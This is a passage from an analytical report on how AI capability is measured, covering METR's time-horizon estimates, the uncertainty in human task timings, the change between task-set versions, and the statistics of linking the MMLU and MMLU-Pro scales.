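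The problem was worst for the strongest models, which could complete nearly all the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The estimate also depended heavily on a few tasks, falling from 12 hours to just over 7 when the minority that METR had published were left out. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and the note suggests that the model was good at the type of problem they contained.

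### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so two tenfold rises, from 3 minutes to 30 and from 30 minutes to 5 hours, look the same. They represent equal progress only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes the task harder for AI by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a curve whose slope could vary. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that took an engineer half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI than one that took a few minutes.

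An AI can therefore cross this range with very little improvement. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty elsewhere, but the whole stretch from 2 to 30 minutes adds only half a unit. An AI that improves by half a unit could then go from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. It would have to improve by almost four more units to multiply its horizon by 15 again, to seven and a half hours.

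The flexible curve was also better than METR's method at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting, on all twelve measures Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the new estimate lay outside METR's original 95% interval.

Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates are almost identical to METR's original time horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons are. The trend on METR's chart may therefore still be a good record of ability at software tasks, with spacing based on the results from all 228 tasks. The labels in minutes and hours are less trustworthy, at least in the lower part of the chart.

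This also affects attempts to convert other scales into human time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Extending both trends, they projected a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028. The longest task in METR's suite takes about 30 hours, so nobody has observed how difficulty rises with task length over most of the range up to 17 weeks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight-line relationship holds for longer tasks, and if difficulty again barely rises with length, a modest improvement in capability would greatly lengthen the horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models of progress to the same results and finds that they fit past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

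METR has since extended the range, publishing *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. Longer tasks of the same kind test whether the line stays straight, but open-ended tasks may require abilities that the earlier tasks did not. The horizon would then measure a broader construct under the same name.

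### Uncertain human times

Any errors in the human times also carry over into the time horizon, and those times are quite uncertain. METR's March note estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results and tried several ways of treating those times. The *doubling time*, which is how long the best AI systems' horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the confidence intervals for the horizons themselves became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between engineers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

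METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. Many of them would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is more robust because an error that affects every task equally cancels out. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, a rise from one hour to four hours is really a rise from 30 minutes to two hours, which is still two doublings.

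Errors that grow or shrink with the length of the task don't cancel. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would cause such an error. Suppose the engineers on the four-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those on the one-hour tasks. The slower engineers would need eight hours for the four-hour tasks, so a rise from one hour to four would really be a rise from one to eight. If that rise took a year, the doubling time would be four months instead of six. To check this, METR would need some engineers to attempt both short and long tasks, as a link between the two.

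### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR had already changed its tasks once before the November update. METR (2026) explains in a February progress report that most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, which was too short for rapidly improving models. METR kept its method and enlarged the task set. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the two versions Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1.

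Costa compared them using seven AI systems with a horizon on both. The link is linear, as in the earlier examples, but on a logarithmic scale:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β·log₂(old horizon)

If β were 1, every horizon would change by the same factor, and the trend would keep its slope. Costa estimates β at 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so each doubling on version 1.0 corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1. A sixteenfold improvement on version 1.0 would become about 28-fold on version 1.1, and a doubling time of six months would become about five, even though the AI systems were the same.

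A chart that takes early values from version 1.0 and later ones from version 1.1 could therefore show an acceleration that came from the change of tasks. Running old systems on the new tasks avoids this problem. Nguyen and Fithian's data for version 1.1 include systems as old as GPT-4, so a chart can use that version throughout, though its slope still depends on which tasks METR chose.

Costa's estimate is reasonable evidence that the new version stretched the scale, but weak evidence of how much. Leaving out one system at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275, so no single system is responsible for the result. However, the estimate's interval only just excludes 1, and the calculation treats the old horizons as exact even though they have wide margins of error.

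### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Costa's second comparison shows that even whether a link stretches the scale can depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Six systems had taken both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Costa fitted a straight line to their scores on each of four scales.

| Scale | Slope of the link |
|---|---|
| Logit (logarithm of the odds of a correct answer) | 0.976 |
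| Probit (a similar scale based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage correct | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.984 |

On the first two scales, moving to MMLU-Pro seems to lower every model's score by about the same amount. On the others, it also spreads the scores further apart.

The slope depends on the scale because scores cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a model improves from 80% to 90% on an old test, raising its odds of a correct answer from 4 to 9. If its odds on a harder new test rise by the same proportion from a starting score of 50%, it will reach about 69%. The slope of new scores against old ones is then 1 on the logit scale. In percentages, the model gained 10 points on the old test and 19 on the new one, a slope of 1.9. On the logarithmic scale, the slope is about 2.8.

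Logit and probit scales suit scores that must fall between 0% and 100%, but as Costa notes, that doesn't make either uniquely correct. The Epoch index and Zhu's scale both use logits, and an analyst who used another scale would get different distances between the same models.

Even a slope near 1 would not make the two tests interchangeable, because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options and demands more reasoning. The six systems' scores could correlate closely because knowledge and reasoning had risen together in those models. The same problem made it hard to separate "reasoning" benchmarks from tests of knowledge. Costa therefore treats the comparison as a stress test of linking and not as evidence that the two tests measure one construct.

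### How many models a bridge needs

With six or seven systems, a bridge can detect only a large change in the scale. Costa calculated the *power* of each comparison, which is its chance of finding a statistically significant departure from a slope of 1, given the size of the true departure. Both comparisons reach the conventional 80% power only when the true slope differs from 1 by about 0.25 or more. For a departure as small as the one estimated between MMLU and MMLU-Pro on the logit scale, where the slope was 0.976, the power is 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm. That estimate therefore can't rule out a moderate stretch of the scale.

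Detecting a 10% error in slope would take about 23 shared systems for the MMLU link and 31 for the time horizon, assuming the additional systems' scores were as noisy and as spread out as the existing ones. An error that size is worth detecting because it would turn a doubling time of six months into five and a half, and the errors of successive links can add up. Systems chosen to cover the whole range of the old test would give a more precise estimate of the slope than the same number of systems with similar scores.

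More results from the same source might not help. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. Those 52 share tasks, scoring and human timings, so a fault in any of these could affect all the results. No comparable programme has followed the same systems for long enough for its results to reveal such a fault.

The choice of systems also determines whether anyone can repeat the link later. Developers eventually withdraw closed models, after which outsiders can no longer run new tests on them. Researchers can test open-weight models on any future version of a benchmark, as long as someone keeps a copy of each model and the software to run it. Costa's sample includes 35 open-weight models, but none of them had a METR time horizon. Testing about two dozen open-weight models, from weak to strong, on each new version would provide a lasting set of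 reference models. They could not anchor the very top of the scale, because the best open models trail the leading closed ones.
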